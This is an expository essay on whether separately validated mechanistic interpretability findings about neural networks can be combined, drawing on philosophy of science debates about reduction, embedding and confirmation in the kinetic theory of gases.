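# Combining separately validated interpretability findings into one model of a neural network

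## What an interpretability finding claims and what combining two requires

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for the parts of a network that carry a given piece of information or perform a given step, and describe them in terms a person can follow. Most results concern one part and one behaviour, such as a neuron in a language model that responds to Python code, or a small network that adds two numbers before it adds a third. Each group tests its own claim with its own inputs and methods. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, an overview of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) judge that work on such partial tasks is valuable but falls short of a holistic understanding of neural networks. A holistic account would have to combine findings, and how far two findings can be combined depends on what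 each claims.

### Parts of a network and descriptions of it

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the network's activation at that layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, with 768 numbers at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). For the six-token prompt "3+5+2=", the activation at one layer therefore consists of 4,608 numbers.

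A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable, such as the tense of a verb, from activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed seven language models for more than 100 properties of text, and in the strictest version they let a probe use only one neuron. In this report, a feature is a direction or other pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for one property, such as a direction along which the activation grows when the text is in French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that some authors instead use the word for the property in the world, and that studying which properties a network represents and studying which patterns represent them are separate lines of research.

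Networks appear to represent more features in a layer than the layer has units, so one unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these features. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, computes a long list of feature strengths f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), most of which are zero, and reconstructs x as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The activation on a line of Python might be split into a "code" feature, an "indentation" feature and a handful of others. The reconstruction loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, in which replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones made the model predict text only as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

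Probes and sparse autoencoders observe the network without changing it, whereas an interchange intervention replaces part of the network's activation with its value on another input. For example, a researcher can run the prompt "the capital of Italy is", copy part of the activation into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the swap locates only what differs between the prompts. It doesn't reveal what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

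To predict the result of a swap, researchers propose a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables and steps that describes the network's computation. For a network that adds three numbers X, Y and Z, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write one candidate as P = X + Y, then O = P + Z, where O is the output. An alignment matches each variable to a part of the network, for example P to a certain 256 directions of one layer's activation. In the exact definition given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, each high-level variable gets its own non-empty set of network variables, no two sets overlap, and a function translates the values of each set into values of its high-level variable. Any remaining network variables are left unassigned.

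An interchange intervention tests a high-level model and its alignment with the network. For example, let the base input be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input be 4 + 5 + 6. In the high-level model, P takes its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The intervention succeeds if the network also outputs 12 when the part aligned with P is given its value from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If they match on every intervention, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the convention of calling it an approximate causal abstraction when accuracy is below 100%.

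### How much a finding claims

Some findings claim only that a variable can be read out. Others claim that changing a variable changes the output, and the most ambitious describe a whole mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these differences with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activation whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that anything later in the network uses the information. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this activation and the refusal. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

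Suppose next that researchers change the activation and the model refuses more often. This shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Other pathways might produce the same effect, and refusal may not require the part they changed. To support a claim about the whole mechanism, they would have to address these gaps too, by identifying the variables, how each depends on the others, and where each is in the network.

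Interchange intervention accuracy is the usual evidence for such a claim, but it tests only part of it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the measure uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Two high-level models with different steps can therefore get the same score if they produce the same outputs under the interventions.

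Papers do not always distinguish between these strengths. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and compared each claim's wording with its evidence. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The study mapped common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of evidence, so the count measures how readers could interpret the claims and does not establish whether the findings are wrong. This ambiguity matters when combining findings, because two papers may both say that a network "encodes" something when one has evidence from a probe and the other from an intervention.

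### Tested range

A finding's tested range is the set of inputs and interventions researchers used to check it. The choice of inputs can determine what the finding is about. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe meant to detect whether a text mentions a politician. The probe could score perfectly on its own data without having found a feature for politicians. If the data contain only names of people, some of them politicians, it may have found a feature for political content of any kind. If the data contain politicians' names and random tokens, it may have found a feature for people.

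Interventions do not remove the problem. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute the logical formula o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3 with 99.7% accuracy. They then looked for a place that carried the final answer, o5, and found a candidate in layer 7 with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. To check whether this middling score was just noise, they linked two inputs whenever swaps between them, in both directions, gave the predicted result, and searched for large groups in which nearly all pairs were linked. The group they found consisted mostly of inputs on which "o1 and o2" was false. On those inputs o5 equals o3, so a feature that tracks only o3 passes every test for the full answer. A researcher who tested only on that group would have reported a near-perfect finding about the wrong variable.

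Even the best test covers only part of the possible range. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that in practice it may be possible to verify an abstraction only on values that arise from the network itself, or on a subset of those, and defines a weaker relation, "interchange abstraction", for what such tests establish. Averages also hide variation within the range. Sharkey and colleagues report work in which a circuit (a subnetwork that researchers identify as performing a task) approximated the network well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual inputs.

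### One unit and two correct findings

A small example shows how the ranges over which findings were tested affect how the findings can be combined. A network has two inputs, X and Y, each 0 or 1. One unit computes h = X + Y, which is the network's output.

One researcher uses only inputs where Y = 0. On these inputs h equals X, so the rule "X is 1 when h is at least 1" always holds. In the high-level model P = X, O = P + Y, with P aligned to h, every interchange between two of her inputs also gives the predicted output. She reports that h carries X. A colleague uses only inputs where X = 0 and reports, on equally good evidence, that h carries Y.

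| X | Y | h | X by her rule | Y by his rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both findings are true on their tested ranges, but h does not determine both variables. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both produce h = 1, so no map from h to pairs can always be correct. The best map returns (0,0) for h = 0, (1,1) for h = 2, and either (1,0) or (0,1) for h = 1. If the four inputs are equally likely, this map is correct 75% of the time. Combining the two researchers' rules gives the correct pair for only half of the inputs, because at h = 1 the rules together return (1,1), which is never correct there.

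The clash is between (1,0), which she tested, and (0,1), which he tested, so the untested input (1,1) is not the cause. Pooling their data would reveal the clash, which stays hidden when only their conclusions are combined. Her intervention result also weakens when tested over all four inputs. These give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping h produces the output her high-level model predicts only in the 8 pairs where both inputs have the same Y. Her accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 50%, and by symmetry so does his.

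### Four ways to combine findings

The weakest way to combine the two findings is to list each with the range where it holds: h carries X when Y = 0, and h carries Y when X = 0. This list is true, but it implies nothing about the case where X = Y = 1 and doesn't connect the two findings.

A switch adds a rule that selects a finding according to the input. For h, the rule might be to use the finding about X when Y = 0, the finding about Y when X = 0 and Y = 1, and neither on (1,1). Pîslar and colleagues build combined models of this kind, in which the input determines which variables are active and some inputs activate none. They also point out that a switch can always raise its accuracy by leaving difficult inputs unexplained, because a model with no internal structure is trivially faithful. One therefore has to report both how many inputs the switch explains and how well it explains them.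 The rule also needs information from outside h, because one cannot tell from h = 1 which finding applies. It doesn't specify what happens when an intervention moves an activation from one group of inputs to the other. In the logic task, Li and colleagues found high accuracy for swaps within each of their two groups and low accuracy for swaps between them.

Two findings can be placed side by side only if each variable has its own part of the network, on the same inputs at the same time. The unit h cannot meet this requirement by itself, because the definition of an alignment does not let the sets for X and Y overlap, and there is only one unit. Adding a second unit d = X − Y makes the separation possible. Neither unit carries X or Y alone, but (h + d)/2 is X and (h − d)/2 is Y on all four inputs, so each variable has its own direction across the two units. Geiger and colleagues treat such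 cases as a change of coordinates. In one of their examples, two units hold two binary variables along axes tilted by 20 degrees, and a rotation gives each variable its own unit. Separating X and Y in this way does not show whether the network later adds them, compares them or ignores one.

In a joint model, both findings follow from one high-level model under one alignment. The single unit h has such a model, in which S = X + Y, O = S, and S is aligned to h. When Y = 0, S equals X, which was her finding, and when X = 0, S equals Y, which was his. The model also gives the value 2 for the input that neither of them tested, fits all 16 swaps, and explains why X and Y cannot both be recovered. The original wording has to change, because the network contains only the sum of X and Y, not either one separately. "h carries X" remains true only as a statement about the sum on half of the inputs.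 The model fits easily in so small an example because S is just the output, and a joint model of a real network would need variables further from the output to be worth much. The philosopher Michael Friedman made a related distinction in physics, between identifying the things a theory describes with parts of a larger structure and merely mapping the description into that structure.

### Relying on several findings at once

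Someone who uses one finding at a time, within its range, may need only a list of findings. Williams and colleagues defend a view close to this. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition and recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often takes several cross-cutting models, each suited to a different aim. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for their purpose.

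Some purposes, though, require using two findings together, and this can go wrong even when neither finding is false. Suppose an engineer wants an alarm for inputs on which X and Y are both 1. She has two published rules, each with a perfect record, and sets the alarm to go off when both give 1. It goes off whenever h is at least 1, which happens on three of the four inputs, and two of those are false alarms. From the joint model she would have seen that both variables are 1 exactly when h = 2, and an alarm set at that threshold would make no errors.

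Changes to a network raise the same difficulty. Setting h to 0 correctly switches off X when Y is 0, but on (1,1) it also erases Y. In practice, whether separately tested changes can be applied together depends on the kind of change. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to a model do not compose, while task vectors (differences in a model's weights that further training on a task produces) can simply be added. They list the conditions under which steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to push behaviour one way) compose among the open research questions.

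## Gases and molecules as the model case for reduction and embedding

Philosophers of physics asked when separately tested descriptions can be joined long before anyone asked this about neural networks. Friedman's *Foundations of Space-Time Theories* (1983) answers by distinguishing identifying from mapping, using the kinetic theory of gases as its example. Morrison's *Reduction and Realism* (1988) sets out Friedman's argument and then criticises it. Friedman and his critics wrote about physics, so the comparison with neural networks extends their argument.

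### What the kinetic theory explains

A physicist can measure the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of the gas in a sealed flask. For one mole of gas (a standard number of molecules), the simplest law connecting them is PV = RT, where R is a constant. According to the kinetic theory, the gas consists of molecules in constant motion. They exert pressure by striking the walls, and the gas is hotter when their average kinetic energy (energy of motion) is greater.

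The simple law ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them, so real gases depart from it. The van der Waals law corrects for both:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, and a accounts for their attraction to one another, which weakens their impact on the walls. Each gas has its own values of a and b. When V is very large, both corrections become negligible and the equation reduces to the simple law.

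Friedman contrasts two readings of this explanation. In a reduction, the physicist identifies the gas with the molecules. Whatever is true of the molecules collectively is then true of the gas, including facts about size and attraction that pressure gauges don't measure, and the van der Waals law is meant to follow from those facts. On what he calls the representationalist reading, the molecules are part of a mathematical structure that the measurements fit into. A physicist who holds this view can still write down the van der Waals law, but she has to add a and b as basic quantities to her description of gases. Morrison reports Friedman's objection that such additions are made only to account for particular observations and provide no background structure that would connect gases with anything else.

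### Submodels and embeddings

Both readings relate two structures, each a set of things with relations among them. The theoretical structure A contains collections of molecules and has relations R₁, …, Rₙ, such as "has a greater average kinetic energy than". The observed structure B contains samples of gas and has relations R′₁, …, R′ₘ, such as "is hotter than". B has no more relations than A (m ≤ n).

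In a reduction, B is a submodel of A, meaning that everything in B is also in A and each R′ᵢ is Rᵢ restricted to the things in B. An embedding requires only a one-to-one map φ from the things in B to things in A that preserves the observed relations. For a relation between two things, this means that R′ᵢ(x, y) holds exactly when Rᵢ(φ(x), φ(y)) holds. Suárez (2005) points out in *The Semantic View, Empirical Adequacy, and Application* that reduction is logically stronger. If B is a submodel of A, the identity map, which sends each thing to itself, embeds B in A, but an embedding does not imply that anything in B is also in A.

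Suppose B contains two samples of gas, b₁ and b₂, and b₂ is hotter. A contains three collections of molecules, c₁, c₂ and c₃, in order of increasing average kinetic energy. A also includes two properties that B lacks: only the molecules of c₂ consist of two atoms, and only those of c₃ attract one another strongly. Three maps preserve "hotter than":

| Embedding | b₁ goes to | b₂ goes to | Two-atom molecules in b₂? | Strong attraction in b₂? |
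|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | c₁ | c₂ | yes | no |
| ψ | c₁ | c₃ | no | yes |
| χ | c₂ | c₃ | no | yes |

The maps match on everything in B but differ on what b₂ is made of. In general, for a property Rⱼ that B lacks (j > m), Rⱼ(φ(b₂)) can be true while Rⱼ(ψ(b₂)) is false. The exceptions are properties definable from the observed relations. For example, "colder than" is "hotter than" with the terms reversed, so it holds in the same cases under every embedding. In a reduction, this difference cannot arise because only one map sends each thing to itself. If b₂ is c₃, its molecules attract each other strongly and do not consist of two atoms.

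In *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories*, a review of Morrison's later book on unification, Muller (2001) argues that this difference matters less than it seems. An embedding only has to preserve the observed relations, so he sees no difficulty if two embeddings differ on other relations. He also argues that an identity map is easy to obtain, because any structure with the same form as B represents the measurements equally well. One can therefore replace B with its image in A, and that image is a submodel. In the example, one can represent the two samples by c₁ and c₂, or by c₁ and c₃. Each pair has its own unique identity map, but the pairs still differ on whether the hotter sample has strong attraction.

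Muller is right that the formal definition does not settle what b₂ is made of. Getting a single answer requires the claim that this flask contains the molecules of c₃, an empirical claim that needs evidence beyond the comparison of temperatures, perhaps from a chemical analysis. If the claim is correct, there is one right answer about b₂'s other properties, but researchers still have to find it. Muller's indifference to disagreeing embeddings is reasonable for someone who only wants the theory to fit the measurements, but less so for anyone who wants to use those other properties.

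### Why embedded descriptions may not combine

Suppose a chemist reports P, that the hotter sample consists of two-atom molecules, and a physicist reports Q, that its molecules attract strongly. If each claims only that some embedding makes the report true, both are right, because φ makes P true and ψ makes Q true. The combined report, "two-atom molecules that attract strongly", is false under every embedding, because no collection in A has both properties. In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is some",

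∃φ P(φ) and ∃φ Q(φ) do not imply ∃φ (P(φ) and Q(φ)).

In the same way, someone in a room may speak Finnish and someone may speak Korean without anyone speaking both.

In a reduction, P and Q are both about the same map, the identity, so if each is true, their conjunction is true. In this example they cannot both be true, so at least one of the two reports is mistaken. The identification reveals this conflict, which the embeddings had hidden.

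Friedman wants to combine whole theories in this way. A physicist who takes molecular theory and atomic theory literally can join them into one theory of molecules made of atoms, and use it to explain chemical bonding, atomic energy and much else. With embeddings alone, one map would take gases into a structure of molecules and another would take chemical substances into a structure of atoms, but nothing would guarantee that the molecules striking the walls of the flask are the ones made of those atoms.

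Friedman also thinks that the joint theory gives the gas law more support. Chemical, thermal and electrical phenomena support the molecular hypothesis, which transfers support to the gas law, and the law would otherwise rest only on the behaviour of gases. How much support is transferred depends on probabilities. Suárez cautions that scientists often apply a theory to phenomena that do not confirm it. In an example he takes from the physicist Pierre Duhem, someone who wants to light an electric bulb measures the voltage of the batteries with instruments that rely on accepted theory. The measurement uses the theory without testing it. Chemical results therefore support molecular theory only if they could also count against it.

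In a later book, Morrison calls the inference from separate embeddings to a joint one invalid, because the two theories may embed the data in different structures, or in the same structure by different maps. Muller replies that the inference is sometimes valid. If φ and ψ send the data to non-overlapping parts of one structure, he suggests using the two maps together. As he states it, this fails, because each map covers all the data, so together they would send every item to two places. It can work if φ covers some items and ψ covers others, provided the combined map also preserves the relations between the two groups. Muller is still right that whether two embeddings combine depends on the theories in question, and that one has to check.

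### Van Fraassen's alternative

Bas van Fraassen argued that science need not identify what it observes with what its theories describe. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate when the observable phenomena can be embedded in at least one of its models, which are structures in which the theory is true. A physicist can therefore believe that pressures and temperatures fit a molecular structure without believing in molecules.

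Friedman objected in 1982 that this position is unstable. If a theory equates statements about gases with statements about molecules, anyone who believes the statements about gases seems committed to those about molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that embedding does not require the equivalence. One can say that the observed gas fits within a molecular structure without saying that the unobservable rest of the structure exists.

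This answer leaves the conjunction problem in place, because each belief still has the form "some model fits". Van Fraassen's account of acceptance suggests a response, because on it accepting a theory also involves a practical commitment to approach new phenomena within the theory's framework and a bet that the theory can account for them. A scientist who accepts both molecular and atomic theory therefore has reason to look for a single theory that fits the phenomena of both. She cannot derive that theory by logic alone, and she must test any candidate she finds.

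Combining two theories is guaranteed to produce a true one only if both are true as they stand. Realists seem better placed to justify combining accepted theories, because they believe these are at least approximately true, but approximate truth does not provide that guarantee. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, nineteenth-century physicists working on the kinetic theory could find no consistent model of the atom. The spectra of different substances required atoms that vibrate, while the heat needed to warm those substances required rigid ones. Quantum mechanics later gave an account that allowed atoms to vibrate, which physicists could not have reached by combining their existing models.

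The episode also supports Friedman in one respect. The two models conflicted because physicists took both to describe the same atoms. A physicist content to use vibrating atoms for spectra and rigid ones for heat would have had less reason to look for a better model.

### Interaction energy and rival models of a gas

Morrison argues that even gases do not fit the submodel account. Suppose the total energy of a gas is H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ, where each Hᵢ depends only on the position and momentum of molecule i. The equations of motion then split into n separate systems, and each molecule's energy stays constant. But the kinetic theory depends on molecules exchanging energy when they collide, so an accurate expression needs mixed terms that depend on several molecules. Physicists usually drop these terms because the forces act only over very small distances and contribute little to averages.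 This approximation is good enough for PV = RT, but it removes the energy exchange the theory depends on.

This objection works against anyone who identifies a gas with a sum of independent molecules. But by Morrison's account, Friedman identifies the gas with molecules that interact according to Newton's laws, and that description includes the mixed terms. Morrison's argument still shows that the model physicists calculate with may differ from the one they could identify with the gas.

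She also objects that parts of the mathematics correspond to nothing material. A molecule of mass m with velocities u, v and w along three axes has kinetic energy m(u² + v² + w²)/2. The term mu²/2 counts as a component of the system with its own energy, but no separate piece of matter has that energy. Muller replies that a component of velocity need not correspond to a piece of matter, because it is part of a property of the whole molecule. This reply is convincing, and it also applies to features spread across many units of a network.

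Muller concedes that the history of the gas laws gives Morrison better evidence. Attraction keeps some molecules from ever reaching the container wall. Van der Waals treated these as exerting a negative pressure, which implied negative values for P. Dieterici proposed a different molecular model to avoid this, and others got a closer fit for some gases by letting the attraction constant *a* decrease as the temperature rises. Physicists model a gas as billiard balls for the ideal gas law, as weakly attracting rigid spheres for the van der Waals law, and as points that repel one another for the equations of heat flow and similar processes, but a gas cannot literally consist of all three.

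Several false models do not rule out a true one that explains why each of them works where it does. Philosophers have noted that a reduction can provide this explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of general relativity, which can justify the past success of Newton's theory of gravitation and so allow physicists to keep using Newton's theory for predictions. But this response weakens Friedman's own example, because he wanted to derive the van der Waals law from the literal properties of molecules, and the derivation uses a model that physicists know to be wrong in other settings.

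### Literal readings without identity

Morrison concludes that one can take a theory literally and still rely on embeddings. She adopts van Fraassen's sense of "literally", in which a theory's claims about molecules are true or false, and a claim that something exists is still read as asserting its existence. A physicist can read the kinetic theory this way, derive laws from it, and remain undecided about whether it is true. The physicist can also use several models of the theory for different purposes and change how they relate to the observations over time. Neither is easy if that relation is identity.

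Morrison is right that a literal reading does not require a reduction, but her proposal does not close the gap in the conjunction argument. If one model of the theory accounts for the pressure of a gas and another for its heat flow, reading both literally does not produce a single model that accounts for both. In the 1988 paper, she says of conjunction only that it becomes suspect as a method if Friedman's account of reduction fails.

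Muller proposes a way to unify theories that requires one shared structure but no identity. A theory T unifies T₁ and T₂ if, for every model M₁ of T₁, there are a model M₂ of T₂ and a model M of T such that both M₁ and M₂ embed in M, and M has fewer free parameters than M₁ and M₂ have together. The same must hold with T₁ and T₂ exchanged. The condition on parameters rules out unifying two theories by simply listing them side by side. Muller offers this as a suggestion that still needs testing against cases. Halvorson (2012), in *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be*, raises the more general difficulty that if a theory is just a class of models, it doesn't include enough to explain what it means for one theory to embed in another. That problem is less pressing for a trained network, which is one definite structure.

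A shared structure can connect two things without showing that they are the same. Morrison (2000), in *Unification, Realism and Inference*, distinguishes theories that show two phenomena to be the same, as light waves are electromagnetic waves, from theories that show them to obey the same laws. Electricity and magnetism were first unified in the second sense, and later in a sense closer to the first. James Clerk Maxwell's equations relate the electric and magnetic fields but keep them as separate quantities. In Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, which Minkowski formulated mathematically in 1908, both belong to a single field, and how it divides into electric and magnetic parts depends on the observer's motion. For a network, the corresponding difference is between a high-level model that links two variables and one that replaces them with a single variable.

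### One network and two correct maps

Researchers can directly observe a neural network's theoretical structure, because they can read every weight (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix what each layer computes) and every activation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can measure and move each atom at will. Van Fraassen withholds belief in molecules because nobody can observe them, a reason that does not apply to weights. But researchers still do not understand what the network is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as entities that researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Researchers can have complete access to a network and still not know which part of it a finding is about.

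In this comparison, the network is A, a finding is B, and an alignment corresponds to the map. The comparison is loose because an alignment pairs each variable with its own part of the network but may translate many different activations into the same value of a variable. Literally reducing a variable to a part means claiming that the variable has all the properties of that part on every input. The earlier unit h = X + Y can equal 2 but X cannot, so the finding that h carries X when Y = 0 is at most an embedding.

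Two maps can also both be correct over the full range of inputs. Suppose a network receives three numbers, X, Y and Z. A unit u computes X + Y, a unit w in the next layer copies u, and the answer is w + Z. The network also has a warning flag that switches from 0 to 1 when u is greater than 10. Two researchers test the same high-level model, P = X + Y and O = P + Z, where O is the answer. One researcher aligns P with u, and the other aligns it with w.

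On the base input X = 4, Y = 3, Z = 1, the sum is 7 and the answer is 8. The source input has X = 6 and Y = 6, so its sum is 12. Copying either u or w from the source changes the answer to 13, as the high-level model predicts. Both alignments reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on the answer. However, copying u turns on the flag, which is not part of the high-level model, while copying w leaves it off.

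One researcher may therefore report that the network's representation of the sum controls the flag, while the other reports that overwriting that representation doesn't affect the flag. Each report is true of some part of the network, but no single part makes both true. An engineer who wants to correct the sum without changing the flag might combine the reports and overwrite u, which could set off the flag. The quantifier problem thus arises even in a network with no hidden parts. Anyone who thinks to ask about the flag can see from the weights that it depends directly on u and not on w. A network with billions of weights is just as open to inspection, but researchers have to know which question to ask.

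A joint model resolves the conflict by giving the two parts separate variables:

- P₁ = X + Y, aligned with u
- flag = 1 if P₁ > 10, otherwise 0
- P₂ = P₁, aligned with w
- O = P₂ + Z

Both reports follow once we specify which variable each one concerns. Under Muller's definition, a joint model unifies two findings only if it is simpler than their two descriptions together. This helps explain why the network itself does not unify them. Every correct finding has a place in the network, but a real network has far more free parameters than any two findings.

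### Networks as containers of explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis would give researchers a common target. It holds that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. The ideal version, which they call an "ur-explanation", accounts for the network's behaviour on some distribution of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that it is unique. They also want explanations to be "ontic", meaning that they refer to real entities and not just useful idealisations. That puts them closer to Friedman than to Morrison, whose use of different models for different purposes resembles the explanatory pluralism of Williams and colleagues.

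Their measure of success is stricter than agreement on outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. In the network with the flag, an explanation that describes every layer has to include both u and w, so it would show that the network holds the sum in two places. Their three conditions for calling an activation a representation would not show this, because u and w each meet all three. The activation must contain information about a property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network treat one value of the property as another.

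Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness still requires a map. It compares the activations an explanation predicts with those the network computes. A high-level model predicts a single value, such as P = 7, which a researcher can compare with a layer's activation only by using the translation rule in an alignment. If many rules give a close match, the uniqueness of the ur-explanation does not determine which one to use.

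Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations also depend on the people who make them. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that features are sparse and lie along directions, and different designs add further assumptions. How precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee requires more detail than rough steering. They also acknowledge that low-level explanations may be hard or impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They again compare this with heat, saying it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. Two researchers could therefore describe the same network accurately and still have no agreed way to translate one description into the other.

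The definition also depends on the distribution of inputs, so even a unique ur-explanation may change with the range tested. If X + Y never exceeds 10, the flag stays at 0, and the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour can leave out the flag. A researcher who draws both base and source inputs from that range will find that copying u and copying w have exactly the same effect on both outputs, and will have no reason to think the choice between them matters.

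## How evidence for one finding can support another

Friedman claims that the molecular theory's success in other fields supports the gas law. According to Morrison, Friedman expects the law to gain support when new evidence raises the theory's probability above the law's previous probability. This works because a theory cannot be more probable than anything it implies. If chemical results raise the molecular theory's probability to 0.8 and the gas law's probability was 0.7, the law's probability must rise to at least 0.8. Support can also pass through a theory that remains improbable, although the gain is then usually smaller.

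### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has two possible findings about a language model. A is that layer 5 encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and B is that layer 9 encodes whether the verb should be plural. She also has a joint model, M, in which layer 5 computes whether the subject is plural and layer 9 copies the result for the verb. M implies both A and B.

She gives M a probability of 0.2. If M is false, she thinks A and B each have a probability of 0.5, independently of each other. Then:

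P(A) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and likewise P(B) = 0.6

P(A and B) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

If findings A and B were independent and each had a probability of 0.6, both would be true with probability 0.36. M raises this to 0.40, so evidence for A also supports B.

She now runs an experiment on layer 5, and the result is nine times as probable if A is true as if A is false (a likelihood ratio of 9). The odds on A rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is a probability of about 0.93. If A is true, B has a probability of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. If A is false, M is false too, and B has a probability of 0.5. Weighting these two cases gives

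P(B) = 0.931 × 0.667 + 0.069 × 0.5 ≈ 0.655.

The experiment did not involve layer 9, but it raised the probability of B from 0.6 to about 0.655 and the probability of M from 0.2 to 0.31. If A and B had been independent, the probability of B would have stayed at 0.6.

The gain is small, and even certainty about A could not take B above 0.667. An equally strong experiment on layer 9 itself would have taken B from 0.6 to 0.93. How much B gains indirectly depends heavily on how likely the findings would be if M were false:

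| Probability of each finding if M is false | B before the experiment on A | B after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.922 |

If almost any trained network would show A, then observing A barely supports M and so barely raises the probability of B. If A would be unlikely without M, observing A more than doubles the probability of B.

### Bridge laws between theories

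Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Confirmation and Reduction*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole theories. They use a modified version of the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which they defend in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010). On Nagel's account, one theory reduces another if the second, or something close to it, follows from the first and a set of bridge laws, which connect terms of one theory with terms of the other.

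Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, illustrates the steps with the simple gas law:

1. The physicist starts from Newton's laws and adds assumptions, for example that molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that move equally in all directions. She derives pV = (2n/3)⟨E⟩, where n is the number of molecules and ⟨E⟩ is their average kinetic energy. This equation contains no temperature.
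2. She adds the bridge law T = (2/3k)⟨E⟩, where k is a constant, and substitutes T for ⟨E⟩. The result is pV = nkT.
3. She compares the result with the law she set out to reduce. Here the two are the same. In other cases the derived law only has to share the original's essential terms and fit the data at least as well.

The added assumptions must not imply the gas law by themselves, and they must use concepts that belong to the molecular theory. Otherwise a physicist could reduce any law to any theory by assuming whatever was missing.

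The bridge law linking temperature to average kinetic energy needs its own support. Tešić argues for it using a frictionless piston between two gases, one with few fast molecules and the other with many slow ones. Even if their pressures are equal, the uneven impacts make the piston jitter, and it passes energy from the fast molecules to the slow ones until the average kinetic energies match. Two gases in contact also reach the same temperature, so gases at equal temperatures have equal average kinetic energies. Physicists can also test the relation, and Tešić cites James Joule's experiments as evidence for it.

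Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues treat the molecular theory and the gas law as independent before the reduction, so evidence specific to the molecular theory doesn't change the probability of the gas law. The reduction connects them in a chain from the molecular theory to the equation derived from it, then to the translated equation, and then to the gas law. If each link makes the next more probable, evidence for either the theory or the law supports the other.

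Their original version assumes the bridge law without representing it explicitly. It gives the translated equation a probability of 1 if the kinetic equation is true and 0 if it is false. Tešić finds three faults with this. First, the kinetic equation implies the gas law only with the bridge law, so the probability of 1 hides an assumption. Second, the probability of 0 makes the implication run in both directions, which makes reduction symmetric and rules out cases in which a theory reduces only some of another's laws. Third, the two equations always have the same probability, although one of them depends on an extra assumption.

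His correction gives the bridge law a probability of its own, b. The translated equation is certain if the kinetic equation and the bridge law are both true, and otherwise has some low probability a. His result amounts to a multiplication along the chain:

gain for the gas law = gain for the molecular theory × s₁ × b(1 − a) × s₂

Here s₁ is how much more probable the kinetic equation is if the molecular theory is true than if it is false, and s₂ is how much more probable the gas law is if the translated equation is true than if it is false. Tešić uses b = 0.7 and a = 0.1 as plausible values. If s₁ and s₂ are also 0.7, raising the probability of the molecular theory by 0.17 raises that of the gas law by about 0.05. If the bridge law were certain, the increase would be about 0.075.

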